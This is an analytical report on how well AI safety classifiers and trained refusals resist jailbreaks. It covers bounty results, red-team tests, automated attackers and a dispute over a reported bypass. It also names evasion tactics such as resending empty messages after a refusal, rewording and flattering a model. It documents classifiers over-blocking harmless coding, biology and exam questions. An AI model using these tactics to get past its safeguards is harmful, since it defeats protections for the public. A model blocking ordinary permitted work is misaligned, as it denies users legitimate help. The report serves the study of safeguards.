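In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks of the time and some aimed specifically at classifiers. The model alone stopped 14% of the attacks, and adding classifiers raised that to over 95%, so the classifiers blocked about 19 of every 20 attacks that the model would have answered.

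The model and the prompts were the same, so little besides the classifiers can explain such a large difference. But the prompts were a fixed list, so the test didn't measure how well the classifiers work against a person who changes their approach after being blocked. Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on machine-written jailbreaks, which may have made the ones in this test easier to catch.

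Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the other matched pair. Anthropic sent both the same broad set of harmful requests. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% and Fable 5, with its classifiers on, to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. These were single requests with no sustained attempt at evasion, and most concerned subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers don't cover.

### Bounties on the first classifiers

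For its first prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But this prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, and any system that blocks that much would be hard to get past.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it. The 339 who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. One used a jailbreak that Anthropic counted as universal, and another used one it considered borderline.

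The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering blocks and retrained the classifiers to stop whatever got through. On the other hand, a determined group could spend longer than a week. The 3,700 hours also can't be used to estimate how long one expert would need, because people who failed spent most of them.

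### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues ran more bounties on the four designs whose running costs they compared. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
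|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages, both separate language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe first, then probe and language model together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last system did best, with one high-risk attack in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, but one attack is very little to draw conclusions from. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes partway through.

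The time successful attackers needed doesn't rise steadily from one system to the next either. The four complete jailbreaks of the first system took an average of 27 hours, by the attackers' own estimates. The one complete jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and the single high-risk attack on the newest system took 30 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the newest system, meaning that no attack got answers to all eight questions. But their own definition requires answers to only a majority of questions, so the one high-risk attack, which got at least six, may well count.

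Bounties can also miss what better-equipped attackers would find. No bounty participant completely broke the two-stage system built from separate language models, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Attacks that succeed can also make the model's answers less accurate. The researchers tested two attacks, similar to those that had beaten the first system, on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other, when guessing would give about 25%. An attacker therefore has good reason to doubt an answer obtained this way. But the gap between the two results suggests that some attacks reduce the model's ability much less than others, and attackers can look for those.

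### Attacks on Fable 5

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of non-stop attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable. It planned to respond quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

One of its tests used an automated attacker, built from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker had up to 400 turns to make a target model complete a short hacking task, and it could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its default cybersecurity safeguards. It also completed most of them with Opus 4.6, which has no safeguards that block such work. It completed 5% with Fable 5.

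Each run used the same attacker and tasks but a different model. Anthropic chose tasks that models like Opus 4.6 could usually do, so lack of ability can't explain Fable 5's low figure. Differences in training might explain part of it. A run against Mythos 5 would have shown how much, but Anthropic didn't publish one.

These tasks are also only a stand-in for the real concern, which is tasks that need Fable 5's greater ability. An attacker who wanted nothing harder than these tasks would use Opus 4.8 instead. The 5% is therefore reassuring only if the harder tasks are at least as difficult to get past Fable 5's classifiers.

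Human testers attacked the safeguards too. Anthropic ran a public and a private bounty with the security company Gray Swan, and gave access to AISI and several firms, including Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE. Participants in the public bounty and most of the firms tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, while AISI and participants in the private bounty tested Fable 5's own safeguards.

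| Testers | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task; none universal |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers at first, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five more looking for a universal one | A working attack on one Firefox flaw, and several simpler tasks; none universal |
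| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | None |
| ALICE | Not stated | None |

The public bounty's 100,000 attempts are less impressive than they look, because they were made in about 1,000 hours. That is one every 36 seconds, so many were probably quick tries. The participants had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation, and unlike the automated attacker, they couldn't go back after a block. The private bounty was short, and its identity checks kept it small. Both successes in the public bounty came on simpler tasks that defenders also perform.

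Together with the automated test, these results allow a rough comparison on one model, Opus 4.8. With the default safeguards, an automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks. With safeguards like Fable 5's, ALICE completed none of the tasks it received, and Trajectory Labs needed days for its hardest success. The attackers were different and only some of the tasks were the same, so the comparison can't reliably measure the safeguards' effect. But the gap is large enough that the stronger safeguards probably account for much of it.

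Within a few hours of getting access, AISI's testers developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. These results suggest that published attacks had stopped working, but that a skilled team could still make a new one within a day. Longer tasks were harder for AISI's testers. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several harmful steps but couldn't reliably complete a whole task.

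AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and it thought a modified version of its attack might succeed on whole tasks. It also warned that the time it spent doesn't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

By September 2026, Anthropic had revised the automated test and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent around 74 hours on the new model and sent more than 6,500 requests, without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions ended with a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

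#### What counts as a break

Some disputes about these classifiers are about how serious a jailbreak must be to count. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic treated the technique Amazon reported in June as a borderline case.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating how serious a jailbreak is, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack using it takes, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however cleverly it gets past the classifiers.

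Rating jailbreaks by severity is more useful than counting them, since one that unlocks a single harmless task isn't comparable to one that unlocks ransomware. But Anthropic wrote the scale and applies it to its own products. In September, it reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the top level, for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. That finding doesn't rule out jailbreaks at lower levels.

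### Where training does most of the work

The 14% from early 2025 is a poor guide to models trained since then. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives better evidence on how much time experts need. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. They got answers about biological misuse from one model in 10 minutes by using a publicly known weakness. For another model, released six months later, they needed a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

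That increase can't be credited to classifiers alone. AISI attributes the progress to several measures that companies had added, including deliberative alignment, live monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for jailbreaks. The two systems were also different models.

Comparing subjects within one model is more informative because the model and the testers stay the same. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), puts the time needed to evade safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Additional monitoring often covers only selected subjects, which probably explains part of the gap. Developers may also train models more heavily to refuse biological misuse, where strict limits disrupt fewer innocent uses.

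Providers differ almost as much. Davies's testers needed about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and about five hours to break others. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

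The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

#### Subjects without a dedicated classifier

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the broadest test of subjects beyond biology and cybersecurity. Franco ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. All three models faced two kinds of attack, one that makes a single attempt and one that keeps trying. Five judge models from different companies then assessed the apparent successes, and Franco counted an answer as harmful if at least four agreed that it was.

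| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| All ten categories | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Both Fable models did far better than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, where they have the strongest classifiers. Results in other categories were mixed. Fable 5.1 did worst on crime and economic harm. That category includes fraud, which Anthropic excludes from the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers unless it involves malware or some other cyber element. In the decisions and advice category, attacks aimed at psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1.

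No cybersecurity classifier protects Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 on these subjects, so the difference between them may reflect a change in training. But Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Anthropic's own tests support that direction. Without its classifiers, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of direct harmful requests, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5. A developer can therefore keep the same classifiers and still release a model that is easier to misuse on subjects the classifiers don't cover.

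Still, training now protects better against older attacks. Franco also tried attacks that didn't adapt to the model's replies, about 47,000 times on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. The success rate was at most 0.5% in every category, including those with no known classifier, so much of this resistance probably comes from the models' training. The attacks that did adapt usually succeeded within one or two steps, and no human expert had to guide them.

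It is hard to tell how much of Fable 5's low overall rate came from its training. In the main comparison, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so for 9%. Franco treats the empty responses as the model declining to reply. But Anthropic says the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so many of the empty responses may have been blocks by a classifier. Less than a tenth of the requests were about cybersecurity, so the cybersecurity classifier can't explain most of the empty responses unless it also blocked many requests on other topics.

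When the models responded, the more persistent attack produced a harmful answer 9.7% of the time with Fable 5 and 10.1% of the time with Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's advantage against that attack came mostly from how often it returned nothing. Against the single attempt, Fable 5's rate was still lower, at 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8, which is better evidence of a difference in training.

### Downloaded weights

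When a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, the trained-in refusals come with the download, but there is no separate safety classifier unless whoever runs the model installs one.

People who hold a model's weights can generally remove its trained-in refusals with little effort, and the developer can't recall the model to fix it. Davies estimates that open-weight models are, on average, about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The two groups overlap considerably, though, and AISI broke some poorly defended hosted models about as quickly as open-weight ones.

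Trained-in dispositions are therefore better than filters at protecting ordinary users of downloaded models from harmful answers they didn't seek. Neither does much to stop someone who sets out to misuse the model. AISI mentions early evidence for a third approach, removing certain harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it. It is still unclear how precisely this works in practice.

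Open models also limit how long a hosted model's classifiers are useful. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall, so others will eventually be able to build one without the safeguards. AISI argues for strong safeguards because they give defenders time to use the new ability to prepare before attackers can get it cheaply.

### The price in hours

For hosted models, the evidence suggests that classifiers make evasion take longer in the areas they cover, often hours or days instead of minutes. The increase is larger for long tasks than for single answers. Classifiers add the most protection when they catch requests that the model would have answered, but Karne found that many guard models fail to do this.

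Evasion may take a real attacker more effort than these hours suggest, because bounty participants can trigger thousands of blocks without losing their accounts. But the effort needed may fall quickly once somebody publishes a working attack, and stay low until the developer retrains the classifier.

Much less is known about how much effort it takes to get past a trained-in refusal where no classifier applies. Franco's study covers many such subjects, but it measures how often automated attacks succeed, not how long a person would need, and it can't fully separate refusals from classifier blocks. Davies reports 10 minutes of expert time for other harmful content, but that figure is from 2025 and isn't broken down by subject. To find out how much protection training alone provides, someone would have to give the same experts equal time with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on fraud and harassment as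 well as hacking.

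## What gives people a reason to evade

A limit that takes ten hours to get past may still attract plenty of attempts, while one that takes ten minutes may attract almost none. Difficulty is only part of the decision, because people also consider what they would gain and what they might lose. Trying to get past a limit is worthwhile if:

$$p\,G > E + q\,L$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and $G$ is how much a full answer would add to what the person already has. $E$ is the effort, $q$ is the chance of getting caught, and $L$ is the resulting loss, such as a suspended account. The made-up figures below give $G$, $E$ and $L$ in hours of the person's time.

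| Person | Chance × gain | Effort | Expected penalty | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked engineer | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1% × 50 = 0.05 | Yes |
| Curious hobbyist | 10% × 1 = 0.1 | −0.5 | 1% × 5 = 0.05 | Yes |
| Criminal with no known method | 2% × 400 = 8 | 40 | 50% × 2 = 1 | No |
| Criminal with a published method | 50% × 400 = 200 | 2 | 50% × 2 = 1 | Yes |

The engineer can reword the question in six minutes, so trying again makes sense. The hobbyist enjoys the attempt and would carry on even with no chance of succeeding. The criminal has by far the most to gain but won't spend a week of work on a 2% chance of success. If somebody posts a working method, the attack becomes well worth trying.

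Penalties also affect these people differently. The engineer would lose an account they need for work, while the criminal would lose a disposable one. Anthropic says people who copy its models' abilities on a large scale often use thousands of fake accounts.

Real people don't calculate this carefully. An engineer may retry out of irritation, or leave after one block that would have taken a minute to get around.

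### Why people jailbreak

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each one to suggest others. The group included a penetration tester, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

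Most of them tried to get around the models' controls in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another described getting stuck for an hour or two on something they hadn't meant to try. Some treated it as a game, with goals such as getting the model to recommend cannibalism. Many also worried about harm, including one who wanted the public to see that AI companies' controls would fail against a clever opponent. Others hoped for a job or for attention online.

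For such people, a stricter limit might be a more appealing puzzle. But most estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, so few would probably have kept going for the days that experts needed against Fable 5.

The interviews can't show how many jailbreakers mean harm. Inie and colleagues recruited people who discussed their attacks in public, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime.

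A later survey of chatbot users suggests that jailbreaking is common and that fun is only one of several motives. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28% of the sample reported having deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. About 13% of the sample had done it for entertainment, 14% to explore what the chatbot could do, and 13% to get specific information. These add up to more than 28% because some people had several reasons. The survey doesn't separate innocent information from dangerous information, so the last group could include both engineers and criminals.

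### What people do after a refusal

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, relied on this randomness to measure how refusals affect real users without running an experiment. Kireyev used public logs of conversations with 15 models to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer to a similar request.

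Kireyev analyzed each model separately on each collection of conversations, and 13 of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. A comparison that ignored the type of request would have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests.

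Other users kept trying after a refusal. In a set of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations selected for risky content, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. About 17% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with under 5% after the model had answered. Of all the messages that followed a refusal, 41% were empty. These made the model respond again, often with the content it had just refused to write.

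An empty message takes almost no effort, so users have reason to send one even if it seldom works. Trained-in refusals are especially vulnerable to this, because a model that refuses only some of the time gives a persistent user a new chance with every attempt. A classifier that reads only the request should give the same text the same score each time. One that also reads the answer is less consistent, because each new answer may score differently.

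Kireyev's results don't show how many people gave up, because the method also counts people as leaving if they asked again in a new chat or went to another model. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and the study measured models' refusals rather than blocks by separate classifiers.

Refusals were also rare in these logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that they made up about 2.5% of responses in one of the two collections that Kireyev used and under 1% in the other. Users complained more about poor answers than about refusals. Some also praised a model to encourage it to go further with a harmful task.

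Repeating a refusal may make people more persistent. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which studied emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, reports that word-for-word repetition stalls the conversation, and the user then either escalates or stops. A classifier that shows the same notice every time could have this effect, especially if the user doesn't know what to change.

There is little evidence on how many people switch to another model. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives no figures, and Perla's business benefits when customers use several models. But the engineer who turned to GLM 5.3 after a block in Claude Code is an example of the behavior Perla describes. Someone who switches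 avoids the limit without a jailbreak, and the developer may never hear about the mistaken block.

### How each design changes the calculation

Researchers have measured little of this directly, so most of the effects below are predictions from the inequality.

| Design | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible block | Attackers learn which wording failed, and honest users know to reword or report it | Reasoned |
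| Hidden intervention | Attackers can't easily tell what failed, but honest users rely on weakened answers | Reasoned |
| Fallback | A full answer adds less, because the user already has a usable one | Reasoned |
| False positives | Honest users reword the request or leave | Measured for models' refusals, but not for classifiers' blocks |
| Verified access | Approved professionals no longer need to evade | Reasoned |

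A hidden limit, which weakens an answer without telling the user, slows attackers more when answers are hard to check. Suppose an attacker tries 20 wordings. With a visible block, the attacker sees each failure at once. If the limit is hidden and each answer takes two hours to check, the attacker needs another 40 hours. Hiding the limit would help much less in cybersecurity, because a hacker can often test an exploit on a copy of the software and see within seconds whether it works.

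Fallback discourages rewording most when the weaker model is nearly good enough. In the table of made-up figures, a full answer saves the engineer three hours. If the fallback model, Opus, has already saved two hours and 45 minutes of that, a full answer adds only 15 minutes. With a one-in-three chance of success, rewording then gains the engineer about five minutes on average and loses about nine, including the expected penalty. If Opus saves only one hour, rewording is still clearly worthwhile. Fallback does little to discourage the criminal, who could have asked Opus in the first place, or the hobbyist, who wants to beat the limit.

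An engineer who can reword a question in six minutes will probably try that before waiting two days for a decision on verified access. Once approved, though, the engineer has less to gain from evasion and more to lose, because Anthropic can withdraw the approval.

### The Amazon report and the suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government penalized Anthropic for a bypass that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found. Shortly after Fable 5 launched on June 9, the researchers found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

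On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that other companies' frontier models were also a concern. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

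Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that President Trump approved the decision to cut off access.

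The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model without government approval, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

#### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

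Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and thought the government had overreacted. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. Moussouris and other security professionals then signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls.

The government didn't publish the order, which makes its concern harder to assess, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. The administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said more specifically that the bypass let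 Fable 5 write proofs of concept, which show that someone can exploit a flaw. Security teams often use these to understand and fix vulnerabilities, but attackers can learn from them too.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. A source on the government side claims in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic at first refused to do anything, but a source close to the company denies this.

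The bypass may not have been the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Officials had also learned that Anthropic had extended Mythos access to about 50 organizations beyond a list they had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China.

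Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but they don't fully resolve the government's concern. A request to find and fix flaws can look the same whether the flaws are obvious or so subtle that only Mythos would find them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't report trying it on harder code. Even so, suspending the model for everyone was a drastic response to results that several available models could reproduce.

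#### The return

Talks in Washington had stalled by June 16. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter classifier that Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding, as Anthropic had warned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some users complained that the model had become stricter about coding and was blocking basic biology questions. The programmer with the image library, who had nothing to do with Amazon's report, was now more likely to be blocked.

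### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute was partly about how dangerous a bypass has to be before anyone should act. Anthropic began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. It has four criteria:

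| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

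These criteria fit the incentive model well. Capability gain is close to $G$ for an attacker, and breadth indicates how many times the attacker can get that gain. The other two measure the effort of obtaining the technique and turning it into an attack. The chance and consequences of getting caught don't affect the score.

Scorers add up the four results to get a level, unless the capability gain is zero, which always means level 0. They can raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

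Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique's capability gain was zero, so it would also be level 0 however easy it was to use. But agreeing on the scale wouldn't necessarily have prevented the dispute, because Anthropic judged the technique by what it had produced, while the government could still worry about what it might produce next. The criteria also don't measure how many harmless requests a fix blocks, so two fixes would look equally good even if one blocked a hundred times as many as the other.

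### Paying for reports and punishing bypasses

Bounties give people a reason to look for weaknesses and report them privately. For the public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with one universal jailbreak. It paid four teams a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

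Such prizes probably won't persuade a criminal who expects to make more from ransomware. They appeal more to hobbyists, who already enjoy the search and might otherwise post their methods for attention. Keeping a method private can matter a great deal, because a published method made the attack worthwhile for the criminal in the first table.

A developer that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives people less reason to report narrow ones, but one that pays for every bypass may receive hundreds of trivial reports and feel pressure to fix them all. Anthropic's newer program for Fable 5 accepts potential cybersecurity jailbreaks in general, and the company proposes to use the severity score to decide how to respond.

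A developer can fix a reported bypass narrowly, or with a wider fix that also blocks harmless requests. When Karne added harmless examples to a guard model's retraining, for instance, the guard flagged far fewer harmless requests and still caught most of the harmful ones. This narrower fix took more work, and a bounty that pays only for bypasses doesn't help developers make it. Developers could also pay for reports of harmless requests that a new fix has started to block.

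Punishing a company for any bypass gives it even more reason to block broadly. If one narrow bypass can take a model off the market, while false positives only annoy customers, the company's safest choice is to block everything that resembles the reported technique. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

Punishment can also discourage people from reporting bypasses. After Amazon's report, defenders lost access to the model along with everyone else. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that employees joked that their company had "snitched". A researcher who finds another bypass may hesitate to tell anyone if doing so is likely to cause another shutdown. The developer also has more reason to insist that the bypass is minor.

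Still, the government's pressure got results. Within 18 days, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, and begun setting up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports. If officials are right that Anthropic initially dismissed Amazon's finding, a bounty alone might not have led to these changes.

The resulting classifier was probably broader than necessary. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and allowed it to look for vulnerabilities, which was most of what Amazon's technique had unlocked. Anthropic still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs to its Opus models. It had also narrowed the biology safeguards in August, after many users complained.

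Anthropic widened the limits under pressure from the government and narrowed them under pressure from customers. One company's decisions over a summer can't establish a general rule, and Anthropic may also have needed time to improve its classifiers. A government that wants better limits, not just wider ones, would have to check whether each fix stops the reported bypass and how many harmless requests it blocks.

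## What outsiders can audit

Few people outside the developer have the access needed to check a fix that way. Anyone auditing a limit would want to know what the rule is, whether the system applies it, how often it errs, and whether it has changed. Classifiers and trained-in dispositions are hard to audit for different reasons.

| Question | Separate classifier | Trained-in disposition |
|---|---|---|
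| What is the rule? | The categories are public, but the detailed rules and thresholds mostly aren't | Long public documents describe the intended behavior |
| Is it applied? | The developer can log every decision | Auditors have to infer it from samples of answers |
| How often does it err? | Logs reveal wrong blocks, but only deliberate tests reveal misses | Estimates depend on the scenarios, the scoring and whether the model recognizes a test |
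| Has it changed? | The developer can compare versions, but can also change the classifier overnight | It stays fixed while the weights do, and each new model needs new tests |

### Rules that outsiders can read

If Anthropic published the thresholds for Fable 5's classifiers, outsiders would learn very little from them alone. People can't interpret a cutoff of 0.3 unless they can run the classifier and see which requests score just above and below it. The programmer with the image library would learn much more from a few hundred borderline requests with the classifier's verdict on each, though publishing those would also help attackers.

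Without the detailed rules, an outsider can't tell whether a particular block is a mistake. If a classifier blocks the programmer's question, it may have misclassified the question or applied the safety margin as Anthropic intended.

For trained-in refusals, anyone can compare a model's answer with the principles that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Those principles describe how the companies want the model to behave, so an auditor still has to find out how closely it meets them.

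### What benchmarkers ran into

A classifier makes a separate decision each time, so its developer can record and count these decisions and compare the system with the classifier on and off. Before launch, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on hacking tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks, but the tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers.

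Outsiders can't see Anthropic's records, but companies that test AI models got a partial view by accident. They wanted to measure Fable 5's abilities, and the classifiers kept interrupting. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects the rates they reported:

| Test | Share that Fable 5 declined or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests | About 8% |
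| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench, a programming test | 100% |

Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus's answers and another that counted every block as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered Fable 5's overall index score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it lowered the model's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

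That drop can only come from questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the test. Because these are exam questions with known answers, few of the blocks can have prevented any harm.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and 22.0% when the evaluators included tasks that Opus had worked on. GPT-5.5 scored about 24% on both sets. Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

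The classifiers were therefore fairly easy to test for wrong blocks, but they made the model behind them much harder to test. An outsider who asks Fable 5 for an exploit normally gets either a block or an answer from Opus, and doesn't learn whether Fable 5's training would have made it decline. Fable 5's empty responses caused the same problem in Franco's jailbreak study. Only Anthropic and the organizations it gives Mythos 5 to can compare the same weights with and without the cybersecurity classifiers.

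Outsiders can inspect a classifier closely if they have access to it, so access is the main obstacle. Anyone can download Llama Guard 3, which let Karne set its threshold and measure what it missed. The probe in Fable 5's safeguard is harder to share because it works only with that model. For the public bounty on Opus 4.8, Anthropic had to train another probe on the same data.

### Finding the mistakes

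A developer's logs are much better for finding wrong blocks than for finding misses. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, reviewers who read 200 of the blocked ones would see that nearly all were mistakes. But the five harmful requests that the classifier missed are among the almost 10 million it allowed, so reviewers sampling those at random would have to read about two million to expect to find one.

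To measure misses, a developer has to send requests it already knows are harmful, and the result depends on who writes them. Outside attackers are valuable because they try things the developer didn't think of.

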